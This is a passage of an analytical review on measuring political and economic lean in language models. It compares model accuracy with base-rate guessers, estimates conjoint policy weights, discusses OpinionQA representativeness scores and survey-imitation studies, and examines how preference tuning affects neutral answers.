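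To compare the camps, the researchers needed items on which the published finding matched one camp's prediction. Of the 878 items that qualified, 507 matched the intervention side's prediction and 371 matched the market side's. The other 178 items matched neither. For example, if one camp expects a policy to raise employment, the other expects it to lower employment, and the study finds no significant effect, the item can't show which way a model leans.

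Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels and agreed with about 94% and 98% of them. The prompt for the labeling models left out each study's finding but included the paper's title, so a model may have remembered the finding of a well-known paper.

### The accuracy gap

All 20 models in the test did worse on split items than on the rest. Closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, fell from 74.5% to 60.8%. Open models, which anyone can download, fell from 63.8% to 51.7%. Seventeen of the 20 were also more accurate when the intervention side was right:

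| | Accuracy, intervention side right | Accuracy, market side right | Gap in points | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
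| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. The last column shows errors toward the intervention side minus errors toward the market side, as a percentage of all errors.

The three exceptions are Gemini 3 Flash and the two larger Claude models. With 507 items on one side and 371 on the other, a single model's gap has a standard error of about three points, so even Opus's −3.3 is consistent with no gap. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of +12.8, so this is not a trait of Claude models in general. Lee and colleagues note that the newest models they tested tend to have the smallest gaps.

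The gap also varied by field, from 1.0 point in trade, which had only 38 items, to 20.2 points in healthcare. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 751 items instead of 878, healthcare was also highest (20.9 points), but taxation was lowest (−1.0). The healthcare result therefore looks fairly stable, while the order of the fields with small gaps doesn't mean much.

### What a guesser would score

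Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models reason less reliably in one ideological direction than in the other. A simpler explanation is that the models predicted the intervention side's answer about as often as it was correct. They predicted it 59.5% of the time, and 57.7% of the 878 studies supported it.

A program that guesses at random, without reading the questions, can show a larger accuracy gap than the average model despite having no political leaning. Suppose it gives the intervention side's answer 57.7% of the time, matching how often that answer is right, and the market side's answer the rest of the time. On average, it will be right on 57.7% of the items where the intervention side was right and 42.3% of the others, a gap of 15.4 points.

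| | Intervention side right | Market side right | Gap | All 878 items | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% | −15.5 |
| Guesses at the base rate | 57.7% | 42.3% | +15.4 | 51.2% | 0 |
| Always picks intervention | 100% | 0% | +100 | 57.7% | +100 |
| Average of the 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% | +10.4 | 65.9% | +4 |

The most accurate of the three guessers also has the largest gap. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would be right most often by always picking the intervention side.

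Real models can answer some of the questions without guessing. Suppose a model answers a share *k* correctly this way and guesses the rest at the base rate. Its accuracy is then *k* + 0.577(1 − *k*) when the intervention side is right and *k* + 0.423(1 − *k*) when the market side is. The two accuracies add up to 1 + *k*. For the average model they add up to 1.301, so *k* is about 0.30 and the gap between them should be 0.70 × 15.4, or 10.8 points. The actual gap is 10.4. The same calculation gives a gap of 9.8 points for closed models (the actual gap is 8.5) and 12.6 for open models (the actual gap is 14.2).

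One would expect a gap of this size from a politically neutral model that had learned how published studies usually turn out. This doesn't prove that the models guess this way, and the reasoning leaves out the possible answers "not significant" and "mixed".

The direction of the errors is a better test. A model can err toward intervention only on the 371 items where the market side was right, and toward the market only on the other 507. The score is the number of errors toward intervention minus the number toward the market, per 100 errors. The base-rate guesser scores zero because it makes about 214 errors of each kind (371 × 0.577 and 507 × 0.423). The 20 models average about +4. This lean toward intervention is real but small, and most of it comes from the open models. It is compatible with the panel study, where models' votes were, if anything, slightly closer to those of Chicago-style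 economists.

Lee and colleagues report that the predictions track the base rate, and they don't claim that ideology alone explains the results. They also point out that the base rate may be skewed, because economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish. If journals prefer papers in which a regulation turns out to work, a model that learned from journals will predict that regulations work. Its answers are then a reasonable guide to what the literature has found, but perhaps not to what a new regulation will do.

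Another hint that ignorance matters more than politics here comes from *EconCausal*, which tested whether models could name the paper behind an item (its title, an author and the journal) from the question alone. Seventeen models appear in both studies. The three that named the most papers (Gemini 3 Flash with 59%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 22%) are also the three with no intervention advantage. A model that knows the literature well has less need to guess. But the recall test had only 68 items, and within individual models, recalling a paper wasn't reliably associated with getting its result right.

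### Checks on the gap

The items where the market side was right may just be harder. To check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate every item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then compared equal numbers of items from each side with the same rating and field. In the earlier version of the analysis, matching only reduced the average gap from 11.5 points to 10.6. The ratings are a bit dubious, since GPT-5 mini was one of the models under test and saw the correct answer while rating. If it shares the lean, it may have rated market-side results as harder because they went against that lean, and matching would then understate the gap.

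Matching can't resolve the base-rate objection, however, because the guesser is right on 57.7% of one kind of item and 42.3% of the other, no matter how many of each the researchers keep.

The gap might also arise because models rarely predict an insignificant effect. If the market side was often right because a program did nothing, models would lose points on those items for reasons unrelated to ideology. Lee and colleagues accounted for this with a regression on all 878 items, controlling for the model, the field, the difficulty rating and the true answer. The odds of a correct prediction were still about 50% higher when the intervention side was right. Controlling for the true answer reduced the coefficient by only about a tenth, so the models' tendency not to predict insignificant effects explains little of the gap.

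The wording of the prompt made little difference either. The main prompt told models to act as expert economists. In a rerun with 16 models and five other wordings, the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing a model a solved example first also didn't help much. On items where the market side was right, closed models scored 66.5% after an example where the market side was also right and 66.9% after one where the other side was right.

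The result that fits the base-rate explanation least well comes from two pairs of Qwen models. Lee and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version:

| | Gap, base | Gap, tuned | Direction of errors, base | Direction of errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +11.5 | +16.4 | −2.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +9.9 | +20.3 | +1.9 | +16.9 |

The base models' errors went about equally in both directions, as the base-rate guesser's would. Tuning made both models more accurate, but the gap widened and the errors moved clearly toward intervention. The gap should have narrowed if the models were only guessing less often, so something in the tuning seems to have added a lean, at least in this family. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because it includes everything Qwen's developers did between the two versions.

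### Three economists take the test

If economists also did better on the pro-intervention items, the gap would look much less peculiar to language models. The only human comparison is in the original *EconCausal* study, where three economists answered ten questions on each task under the same instructions as the models.

On the basic task of predicting an effect, the economists got 15 of 30 answers right. They scored 36% on the economics questions and 70% on the finance questions, while closed models averaged 56% and 92%. In another task, each question came with the result of a related study, and economists and closed models scored about the same (70% and 69%). Economists did better (47% against 36%) when the related study's result differed from the right answer, which suggests that they were less inclined to assume that a finding from one place holds in another. But when the researchers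 deliberately gave a false result for the related study, economists got 23% right and closed models 50%.

With so few answers, a score of 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The three economists had also helped validate the dataset more than eight months earlier, and the researchers didn't match questions to the economists' specialties. An expert on hospital mergers might do no better than a well-read layperson on a question about Chinese crop insurance.

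Most importantly for the question of ideology, the study doesn't break down the economists' answers by which camp was right. Thirty answers would be too few for this, since only about one item in ten is a split item. A few dozen economists answering a hundred split items each would be enough to find out whether their accuracy also depends on which camp was right.

### Putting weights on unemployment and inflation

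Even a model that knew exactly what policies do would have to weigh their consequences. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) measured how models do this with a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to learn which features of a candidate or policy sway people. The first version, from July 2025, mainly tested GPT-4o mini. The prompt cast the model as a minister or central bank governor of "Country X" and described a proposed fiscal stimulus, interest-rate decision, trade liberalization, tax reform or regulatory reform. It then listed staff forecasts for seven outcomes, and the model rated its support for the proposal from 0 to 100.

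Each of the seven outcomes had two settings. For example, inflation would either stay near 2% or reach 5%, and public debt would either stay below 60% of GDP or reach 90%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, would either fall or rise by two points. These settings make 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times for each of the five policies, for a total of 64,000 ratings.

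Every setting appears equally often with every other, so the weight on an outcome is the difference between two average ratings. Forecasts with low unemployment had an average rating of 69 and those with high unemployment had an average of 53, so the weight on unemployment is about −16. A regression estimates all seven weights at once. It assumes that the weights add up, which works well here, and it explains over 80% of the variation in the ratings.

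| Change in rating | Unemployment | Inequality | Public debt | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all five policies | −15.9 | −14.3 | −9.0 | −7.1 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, interest rates only | −17.5 | −14.0 | −9.6 | −12.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, stimulus | −36.1 | −16.3 | −17.7 | −6.9 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, stimulus | −41.7 | −9.9 | −5.8 | −2.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stimulus | −22.6 | −17.4 | −12.4 | −11.9 | −0.9 |

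In GPT-4o mini's ratings, high unemployment had a weight of −15.9 and high inflation had a weight of −7.1. The model would therefore rate a proposal with high inflation and low unemployment about nine points higher than an otherwise identical one with low inflation and high unemployment. The other two outcomes, environmental harm and the risk of bank stress, had weights of −14.5 and −12.7.

Every model that Chupilkin tested on the stimulus scenario gave unemployment the most weight, which is natural for a policy meant to create jobs. In the interest-rate scenario, GPT-4o mini gave inflation more weight when it played a central banker, but still less than inequality or pollution (−15.9). This result is more surprising, because few real central bankers would say they rank inflation below those concerns.

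Ranking the weights is risky because they depend heavily on the settings. If the forecast had put inflation at 15% instead of 5%, inflation would presumably have had a larger weight. The problem is clearest for growth, where the "low" setting was half a percentage point above the baseline forecast and the "high" setting was two points above. Both growth settings were therefore good news, while most of the other outcomes had one good setting and one bad one.

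This may be why the paper's account of growth changed. In July, growth was the least important outcome in most scenarios, and Chupilkin listed it with inflation and debt among the traditional concerns that models give little weight to. The abstract of the December version reports that most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality over low inflation and low debt. The December version also adds tests with different numbers, which found loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains. Loss aversion would fit with a weak response to growth when both settings are gains. Both versions found that models give more weight to unemployment and inequality than to inflation and debt.

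### Left of whom?

Chupilkin titled both versions *Left Leaning Models* and wrote in the July version that the weights suggest what some may call a left-of-center orientation. But that experiment had no human respondents, and a weight of −16 on unemployment is left-leaning only if people in the middle or on the right would give unemployment less weight.

Studies differ on how much weight the public gives inflation relative to growth and unemployment. In Verasight's *How people weigh growth and inflation* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 73% preferred high inflation with a thriving economy and low unemployment to low inflation with a recession and high unemployment. A model that makes the same choice agrees with that majority. Pfajfar and Winkler (2025) found in *Households' Preferences Over Inflation and Monetary Policy Tradeoffs* that American households on average give inflation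 and unemployment nearly equal weight. Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025) found in *Processing macroeconomic signals* that inflation was the dominant factor in how voters responded to news about growth, unemployment, inflation and the stock market.

The models seem unusually tolerant of inflation compared with the voters in that last study, but ordinary compared with Verasight's respondents. None of the three studies used Chupilkin's forecasts, and people's answers, like models', depend on the economic conditions in the question. The Verasight question, for instance, paired low inflation with a recession, which is hard for anyone to accept.

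But the experiment also contains a small piece of evidence against a strong preference for government spending. The forecasts were the same for all five policies, so differences in average rating reflect the policy or the role. GPT-4o mini gave trade liberalization the highest average (64.5) and fiscal stimulus a lower one (61.1). A model that strongly favored government spending would probably have rated fiscal stimulus above trade liberalization.

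A proper test would give the same forecasts to Democrats, Republicans and economists and calculate weights for each group. If a model's weights were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans', "left-leaning" would be a fair description, at least in America, unless they were closest to the economists', in which case it would be misleading. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) has already used this method of comparison. It gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories, which differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions, and asked which life they would rather have. Because it collected people's answers as well as the model's, it could show that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

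## Models' answers compared with public opinion polls

Opinion polls can show which groups a model resembles when it disagrees with economists, because pollsters record each respondent's income, education and politics along with the answers. Most of this work follows a method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, from 15 American polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. They compared nine models' answers with those of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Republicans, widowed people and those with incomes under $30,000.

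### Measuring opinion distance

A poll produces a spread of answers to each question, so the researchers needed a spread from each model too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could get this without asking the question repeatedly. They ended the prompt where the answer letter belongs and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and so on. They then set aside the "refused" option and rescaled the others to add up to 100%. In the paper's illustration, a question about guns, "a great deal" gets 55%, "a fair amount" gets 45%, and the other two options get almost nothing.

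Opinion distance is a measure of how far apart two such spreads are. It is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting along the scale that would turn one spread into the other, divided by the largest amount possible. For a question with *N* ordered options,

distance = (|M₁ − G₁| + |M₂ − G₂| + … + |M₍N−1₎ − G₍N−1₎|) / (N − 1),

where Mₖ is the model's total probability for options 1 to *k*, and Gₖ is the share of the group that chose one of those options. Identical spreads have a distance of 0. If the model and the whole group are at opposite ends of the scale, the distance is 1. An answer such as "neither good nor bad" goes in the middle of the scale even if the pollster listed it last. A model's representativeness score for a group is 1 minus the average distance over all the questions.

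In a hypothetical survey question with four options, all of a model's answers are option 2, while the public splits 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Matching the public's split would mean moving 20% of the model's answers down one step, 30% up one step and 10% up two steps. That makes 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7 steps, and dividing by 3, the number of steps between the first and last options, gives a distance of 0.233. Economists split 5%, 25%, 50% and 20%, which takes 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.95 steps, a distance of 0.317, so the model is closer to the public than to economists.

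| Who answers | Distance from the public | Distance from economists |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all on option 2 | 0.233 | 0.317 |
| Model, all on option 3 | 0.300 | 0.183 |
| Model, 25% on each option | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Economists | 0.183 | 0 |
| One random member of the public, on average | 0.327 | 0.343 |

The other rows show a problem with the measure, because anyone who gives a single firm answer scores badly, whatever the answer is. The model that picked option 2 is further from both groups than a model that ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly. It is also further from the public than the economists are, even though it gave the public's most common answer and the economists didn't. The average member of the public is even further from the public as a whole.

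### Base models resembled the poor, tuned models the educated

Santurkar and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs that were available in early 2023, several generations behind today's chatbots. The base models came closest to people with low incomes, little education and moderate politics. OpenAI's most recent tuned models came closest to liberals, the well-educated and the well-off. Here are the scores of OpenAI's large base model, davinci, and its newest tuned model at the time, text-davinci-003:

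| Representativeness | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

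The tuned model was further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals. It ended up closest to liberals because its distance from them grew the least, but people often cite this closeness as evidence that tuning moves models toward liberals.

Much of the fall probably comes from the tuned model, text-davinci-003, putting more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. As the invented item shows, this lowers the score for every group even if the model's most likely answer stays the same. It also weakens one of the paper's more striking comparisons, that each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public than any model was. A group has a spread of opinions, while text-davinci-003 answered more like a single person, who would also score badly.

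To see whether the model also leaned one way, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each political group's answers so that nearly all of them fell on the group's most common choice. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched these adjusted answers well for liberals and moderates. The researchers describe the model's answers as close to a caricature, with 99% approval of Joe Biden, for example. The model did lean, but the lean was fairly small compared with the concentration of its answers on single options. Its scores for liberals and for the very conservative differed by 0.06, or less than a fifth of a step on a four-option question.

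It is harder to say whether preference tuning caused any of this. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, so the table compares two related models, not one model before and after tuning. The earlier text-davinci-001 had similarly low scores (0.716 for moderates), even though OpenAI had tuned it on answers written by people, without preference ratings. AI21's tuned model hardly differed from its base models. Matched pairs of base and tuned models give better evidence.

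The researchers do give a reason to think the raters influenced the models' answers. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models resembled are similar to the people OpenAI had hired to rate an earlier model's answers, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. However, OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for the models tested here. Even if raters did pass on their views, it isn't clear how this would affect a model's economic views. OpinionQA has no group of economists, and people with postgraduate degrees are a poor substitute, since Nordhaus and Rivers found that education predicted agreement with economists less well than ideology did.

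### Random answers can look representative

The match between base models' answers and those of people who didn't finish high school is less certain, because it doesn't fit well with Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that base models reflect the people who write on the internet.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, give a better explanation of why models seem to represent some groups more than others. They gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau uses to collect facts about households. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and they favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were close to random. The models therefore seemed to represent whichever groups had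 answers closest to an even split.

OpinionQA's own results fit this well. The smallest model, ada (350 million parameters, compared with davinci's 175 billion), had the highest score for nearly every group. When the researchers told models which group to imitate, every model's score improved except ada's. A model that ignores the question would behave like this. Santurkar and colleagues got the same overall pattern when they shuffled the answer options, but shuffling only removes the bias toward particular letters. Nearly random answers will still look most like those of the groups with the most even split.

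This objection doesn't apply to text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even. Later work mostly supports the finding about tuned models. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports a persistent mismatch between models' answers and the spread of human opinion. It also cites several studies that found a left-libertarian lean in the major tuned models, though those studies used political quizzes and voting-advice questionnaires rather than representative polls.

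### What OpinionQA shows about economics

OpinionQA has 94 questions on the economy and inequality, including one on how much weak regulation of corporations contributes to inequality. The researchers show their results for each topic as colored dots that mark the group closest to each model. They don't give a score for economic questions that could be compared with the scores above.

A model's overall resemblance to a group doesn't carry over very well to individual topics. Averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology, the group closest to text-davinci-003 overall was also the closest on a given topic only 57.5% of the time. For example, this generally liberal model matched conservatives on religion. The results were more consistent for education level, where OpenAI's preference-tuned models resembled the same groups across many topics. An overall liberal lean is therefore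 only weak evidence of a liberal lean on economics.

Some of the poll questions also make little sense for a model. OpinionQA includes questions about how often respondents worry about their debts and whether they fear losing their jobs. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses 736 questions from the same source, gives as its example a question about whether the respondent's household lives comfortably or struggles to meet basic expenses. A model has no household, so its answer is not evidence of its economic views, but the answer can still raise or lower an average score.

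*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports evidence that a model's economic answers can shift along with the rest of its politics. Researchers gave models further training on narrow sets of politically slanted material, then tested them on 1,506 questions from the same Pew polls. Training on left-leaning economic material produced a model whose score was 0.073 higher for Democrats than for Republicans, compared with a difference of 0.039 for text-davinci-003. The poll on economic inequality was among those where answers moved substantially, even when the left-coded training material was about music rather than economics.

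### ChatGPT and European voters

Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, compared ChatGPT with respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked it 16 of the survey's questions, 30 times each, and also had it place itself on a left–right scale from 1 to 11. Its placements averaged 4.65, somewhat left of the midpoint of 6. They then used about 350,000 survey responses from 2002 to 2020 to find the political groups whose answers matched ChatGPT's. The matching position averaged 1.81, near the left end of the scale.

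The researchers call the difference between these two numbers, 2.84 points, self-perception bias. It was largest for environmental questions and smaller but still significant for the four questions on inequality, which included whether a fair society distributes income and wealth equally. It wasn't significantly different from zero for the four questions on the size of government, such as whether the state should provide health care or a job for everyone.

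The method exaggerates how far left ChatGPT is because Becchetti and Solferino compare its answer with the average answer of each left–right group, rather than with individuals' answers. If the far left averaged 4.3 and the far right 3.6 on a five-point question about subsidies for renewable energy, and ChatGPT always answered 5, it would count as more left-wing than the far left, even if many centrists had also answered 5. The published figures show signs of this. On the environmental questions, the left–right position that matches ChatGPT's answers works out at about 0.6, below the scale's minimum of 1.

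The result on government compares ChatGPT's answers with its description of itself, which was already left of center. A gap of zero would therefore mean that the answers were about as left-wing as that description, not that they were neutral. Four questions are also too few to rule out a moderate gap.

Still, a model that leans further left on inequality than on the role of government resembles Chupilkin's finding that GPT-4o mini gave inequality a lot of weight but rated trade liberalization above fiscal stimulus. Both findings are mostly about values. Economists can't settle whether differences in living standards should be small, so a model that leans left on that question hasn't necessarily made an economic mistake.

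### Do chatbots pull people toward the experts?

In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate, "expert-aligned" ones. Grok pulled conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the center-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism. The survey data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large poll of American adults, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

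No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. To estimate each user's opinion after the conversation, Burn-Murdoch then calculated

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer.

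Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight came from a study of chatbots instructed to persuade people, which isn't what chatbots normally do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that opinions moved by about 8 to 11 percentage points in experiments of this kind. A 20% weight would produce a shift of that size if the user and the chatbot started 40 to 55 points apart, so the number isn't absurd. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that people may not choose to have them outside an experiment.

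A more basic problem with the formula is that if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the gap between any two users shrinks by exactly 20%, whatever the answer is. Under this formula, even a chatbot that told everybody to abolish private property would bring people's opinions closer together. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair, since the article says that the result holds when chatbots know the user's politics. But the formula makes this check easy to pass. If the chatbot's answers to two users differ by half as much as the users' own opinions, the gap still shrinks by 10%. It would widen only if the answers were further apart than the opinions.

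However, hardliners on both sides can move inward only if the chatbots' answers fall between theirs. The formula doesn't determine where those answers fall, so finding that they fall in between is useful.

A moderate view can also differ from the expert view. The Cooperative Election Study polls ordinary people, so the middle of its scale is the middle of public opinion. Where the public and economists disagree, as on "Buy American" rules, a chatbot that moves people toward the average voter's view moves them further from that of economists.

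### Asking a model to imitate the public

These results concern models' default answers, but OpinionQA also tested how well models could imitate 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The researchers told each model to answer as if it were, for example, a Democrat. They tried three phrasings and kept the best one for each question. Most models' scores improved modestly, but the differences between groups remained. When imitating Republicans, davinci scored 0.832 and the tuned text-davinci-003 scored only 0.748. The tuned model's low score would be expected if it gave every Republican nearly the same opinion.

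Later studies found the same problem in newer models. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which used an American election survey from 2020, found that models consistently overestimate the share of a group that holds its most common opinion. Models can also imitate some people less accurately than others. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reproduced Chinese views on capitalism poorly, mainly because it was inaccurate for people with low incomes or no college degree.

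GPT-4o mini matched poll results more closely when prompted to estimate a group's answers than when prompted to role-play its members. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested the model on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one condition, the model played a member of the group 20 times. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group chose each option. The estimates were closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. The role-played answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation 0.42 below the real one on average, while the estimates varied slightly too much (0.04 above).

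The model could therefore estimate reasonably well how much people disagree, but its role-played answers didn't reflect this. Some of the survey's results may have been in its training data, since they came out before its knowledge cutoff. Even so, a narrow spread of role-played answers is a poor guide to what a model can report about the public.

### Imitating households' beliefs about inflation

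The most detailed test on an economic subject is the Bank of England study by Anesti and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 played respondents to the Bank's inflation survey. The main test used the February 2023 survey, when British inflation was near its peak. Each prompt gave the respondent's age, income and other traits, along with recent inflation rates for food (17%), restaurants (9.8%), energy (88%) and everything else (5%). The model chose from the survey's list of possible price changes over the past year. Its training data ended in September 2021, before inflation surged, so it shouldn't have been able to recall the answer.

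| Average inflation rate | Survey respondents | GPT-3.5 playing them |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| One year ahead | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Two years ahead | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Five years ahead | 3.9% | 5.4% |

The model came close for the past year, when official inflation was 9.2%, but the prompt contained most of the answer. Without the price figures, the model's average was 2.7%. Weighting the four rates by their shares of household spending gives about 9.9%, which is nearly as close. The results also use the temperature setting that the researchers found best matched people's answers in the previous survey. For longer horizons, where the prompt helped less, the model's inflation forecasts stayed higher than people's.

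GPT-3.5 did not reproduce individual people's answers. The correlation between a real person's answer about prices over the past year and the answer GPT-3.5 gave when playing that person was −0.01, and only 0.03 with the temperature set to zero. A high correlation was never likely, because the prompts left out nearly everything that makes one person's view of prices different from their neighbor's. Still, the result shows that a model's answers can match the public's well on average while predicting almost nothing about how individuals answer.

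The study also shows that GPT-3.5 reproduced a common error, which is to pay too much attention to food prices because people see them every week. Food and restaurants made up 17% of household spending, so a one-point rise in their inflation rate should raise the overall rate by about 0.17 points. In the survey's past data, a one-point rise was associated with a rise of about 0.31 points in the inflation people perceived. In GPT-3.5's answers at zero temperature, it produced a rise of 0.68 points. The two estimates come from different methods, but they suggest that the model overreacted to food prices as people do, with a response about twice as large. Similarly, in OpinionQA, the tuned model exaggerated a group's typical opinion.

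When it came to age differences, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to official statistics than to the views of the people it was supposed to imitate. Other things equal, people aged 55 to 64 thought inflation was five percentage points higher than people aged 16 to 24 did. According to official statistics, the older group's actual inflation rate was about half a point lower. GPT-3.5's estimate was 0.4 points lower for the older group, again at zero temperature. The researchers suggest that older people's memories of past inflation make them more pessimistic. If so, telling GPT-3.5 a person's age wasn't enough for it to reproduce this effect.

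### Knowing a popular error without endorsing it

When GPT-3.5 plays a shopper who overrates food prices, it is following the prompt, so this doesn't show that it would make the same mistake when answering for itself. To test whether a model endorses a popular error or can only describe it, a researcher could ask three questions about "Buy American" rules: whether they help manufacturing employment, what percentage of Americans think so, and what percentage of economists do. If the model answers no and estimates that most Americans would say yes, it can describe the popular error without endorsing it. If it answers yes but correctly estimates that few economists agree, it is giving the popular answer despite having accurate information about economists' views. That would be expected if raters had rewarded the popular answer, although the model could also have learned to give it from its original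 training text. If it answers yes and estimates that most economists agree, it probably just has wrong information about economists' views.

Neither OpinionQA nor the inflation study asked all three questions. This makes OpinionQA's comparison of base and tuned models especially hard to interpret. When a base model continues a survey form, its answer is in effect a guess at which box some unknown respondent ticked. A tuned model is more likely to answer as itself. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from whose answer the model is giving, even if tuning left it just as able to predict public opinion.

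## What preference tuning changes

A chatbot's answers don't show which stage of training produced its views. Comparing a base model with its tuned version narrows this down but doesn't isolate preference tuning. Developers usually train the base model to imitate example answers first, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then tune it on preferences, so the comparison captures the effect of both stages.

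### More neutral answers, and more certain ones

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models to react to 4,600 posts on X by politicians from the ruling and opposition blocs of 23 countries. To compare matched pairs, they used five multiple-choice prompts per post, asking whether the model agreed with it, supported it and so on. The models could answer support, oppose, neutral or not sure.

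| | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned | Agreement across prompts, base → tuned | Same, without neutral and unsure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

All three models gave neutral answers much more often after tuning. Tuned Gemma was also more likely to be neutral under one wording and take a side under another, but no more likely to switch sides. This made it seem less consistent, but the drop disappears when neutral and unsure answers are removed. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have encouraged neutrality. The posts cover every kind of political dispute, though, and a model might stay neutral about a politician's post but readily answer a question about tariffs.

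A second study seems to point the other way. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 questions from a voting-advice questionnaire and asked them to predict whether the same person would answer "yes" or "no" to one more statement. They repeated this for 192 politicians and seven statements, and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes".

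| | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation | Typical certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 | 75–25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 44.4% | 38.0 | 88–12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 | 60–40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 50.4% | 41.0 | 91–9 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, converts each model's average uncertainty into an equivalent split between the more likely and less likely answer. The larger Llama's base and tuned versions have nearly the same average, but the base version stayed around 50% while the tuned version was usually close to 0% or 100%. If the average is 50%, the standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points.

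These results are compatible because the two studies offered different options. Tuning can make a model surer of one answer, and that answer can be "neutral". Here is an invented example:

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Not sure | Recorded answer | "Support" if it must pick a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% | Support | 54% |
| Tuned model | 4% | 1% | 94% | 1% | Neutral | 80% |

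Tuning changes the model's answer from supportive to neutral when it has four options, but from nearly even odds to a clear "yes" when it has two. The last column assumes that removing options doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others, which isn't always true of real models. A model can also be certain of its answer without choosing a strong one, and the models in the panel study almost never chose "strongly agree".

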